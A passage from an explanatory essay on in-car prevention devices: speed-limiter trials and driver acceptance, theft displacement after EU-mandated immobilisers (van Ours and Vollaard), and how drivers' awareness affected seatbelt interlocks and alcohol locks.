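Trials have also found that stricter designs slow people down more. *Effectiveness and Acceptance of Adaptive Intelligent Speed Adaptation Systems* reports a simulator test of a device that adapted to the driver and the situation. It reduced maximum speeds by 5 per cent and average speeds by 3 per cent, less than a mandatory limiter did. London tried ISA on buses, whose drivers cannot choose a different vehicle or sell the one they have. Speeding fell from 15–18 per cent to 1–3 per cent, with the clearest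 improvement around 20 mph zones.

Private drivers can, so their feelings matter more. In an American survey, only about half of drivers said they would accept a resisting pedal or a limiter. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, people were 21 per cent more likely to say they would keep the pedal switched on than the limiter. Only a quarter to a third would accept a device that activated at one or two miles per hour over the limit, but most would accept one that activated at ten over.

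A trial in New South Wales, Australia, helps to explain this. According to The Motor Report's *RTA NSW*, participants became frustrated, probably in part because many people regard driving slightly over the limit as normal. According to the report on the trial, slowing people down was likely to be especially hard when they felt they needed to speed, for instance when late for an appointment. Many participants also thought that nobody should be fined for going a few kilometres per hour over the limit.

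Drivers who think a speed limit is unreasonably strict will resent a fine from a speed camera as well as a limiter. But a camera affects only the stretch of road where it stands, and a driver who is late can decide that the risk of a fine is worth it. A limiter without an override applies on every road and removes that choice. But it also spares the driver the fine, and it can work without anyone learning where the driver has been, whereas a camera has to identify the car.

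Designers may be able to make ISA less annoying without making it less effective. In a simulator study, ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, compared several ways for ISA to communicate with drivers, who rated each for frustration, usefulness, annoyance and other qualities. The drivers' speeds did not differ significantly between versions. A larger study might find a difference, but this one gives designers little reason to choose an irritating version in the hope that it will work better.

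Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) note that the European Union requires intelligent speed assistance in new vehicles but does not specify exactly how it should communicate with the driver. The EU also lets drivers override the system. By contrast, American states began passing laws in 2025 that put speed limiters in the cars of repeat speeders. Like alcohol locks for convicted drivers, these limiters restrict only people who already have a record.

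### Where the car thieves went

People can also respond to a block by committing the offence elsewhere, which criminologists call *displacement*. A drink-driver whose car has an alcohol lock might borrow his brother's car. Steering locks raised the same concern about theft decades ago, but some of the best evidence on displacement concerns a later device, the electronic immobiliser, which prevents hot-wiring by keeping the engine from starting without the right key.

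The EU made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this change as a natural experiment. Owners who worry about theft are normally more likely to buy security devices, which makes it hard to compare cars with and without them. In this case, whether a car had an immobiliser depended mainly on when it was built.

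The researchers analysed thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. For each model, age and calendar year, they estimated

ln(*theft rate*) = β × *I* + effects of calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture + error,

where *I* is the share of those cars that had an immobiliser as standard and β measures its effect. The other terms allow for the fact that, for example, old cars and expensive models have different risks of theft. Because manufacturers introduced the device in different years for different models, the researchers could separate its effect from a general improvement in newer cars.

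Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that an immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. Thefts of older cars without one rose by about 26 per cent, which suggests that some thieves moved on to easier targets, although this estimate was imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first, they put the net reduction at 46 per cent. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the later published version, puts it at 40 per cent and estimates that 34 cars had to be fitted with the device to prevent one theft. At €50 each, that comes to €1,700 per theft prevented.

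The fall in total thefts also depends on how many cars have the device. If all cars started with the same risk and a share *s* of them had immobilisers, the earlier estimates imply that total thefts would fall by

0.72*s* − 0.26(1 − *s*).

The figure is 23 per cent with half the cars protected and 62 per cent with nine in ten protected. This is only a rough guide, because displacement probably changes as unprotected cars become scarcer. Even so, during the changeover, people who could afford a new car became safer partly because offences shifted to the cars of people who could not.

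Thieves do not appear to have turned to motorcycles, since motorcycle thefts were falling throughout the period. Van Ours and Vollaard did not study other crimes, so some thieves could have moved to those. Some thieves kept stealing cars by taking keys from homes, changing rooms and restaurant coats, or by removing cars on flatbed trucks. About ten years after the immobiliser was introduced, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Reprogramming took skill and preparation, so it was less practical for teenage joyriders.

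The United States had no rule like the EU's, and immobilisers spread much more slowly there. Twenty years after they first appeared, about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars. In the early 2020s, American thieves targeted Hyundai and Kia models sold without immobilisers. This suggests how much some car theft depends on opportunity, but it does not prove that the thieves would otherwise have stolen different cars. Videos showing how to steal these models may have attracted people who had never stolen a car before.

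### What the drivers knew

The immobiliser avoided the political trouble that ended the seatbelt interlock, and one likely reason is that it rarely inconveniences its owner. The other devices all noticeably interfere with the driver. The interlock had a warning light and a buzzer, the alcohol lock requires the driver to blow into it, and a driver can feel a limiter holding the car back.

This knowledge affected how well the devices worked. American car owners learned from one another how to defeat the interlock, and convicted drivers turned down alcohol locks because they knew what the locks would do. If a town secretly put alcohol sensors in its cars, drivers would not know to unplug them, so the sensors might last longer than the interlock did, but perhaps not by much. The interlock malfunctioned in about one car in five, and if the sensors failed as often, mechanics would soon find them.

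None of these cases tests silent prevention, so they cannot show whether drivers would feel freer under a block they did not know about. The immobiliser comes closest, because passers-by cannot see it and many owners do not realise they have one. Answers to a British survey in 2006–07 implied that 46 per cent of cars had an immobiliser, but van Ours and Vollaard calculate that the true figure was at least 70 per cent. However, the people it blocked were thieves, and the researchers counted thefts but did not study how free the thieves felt.
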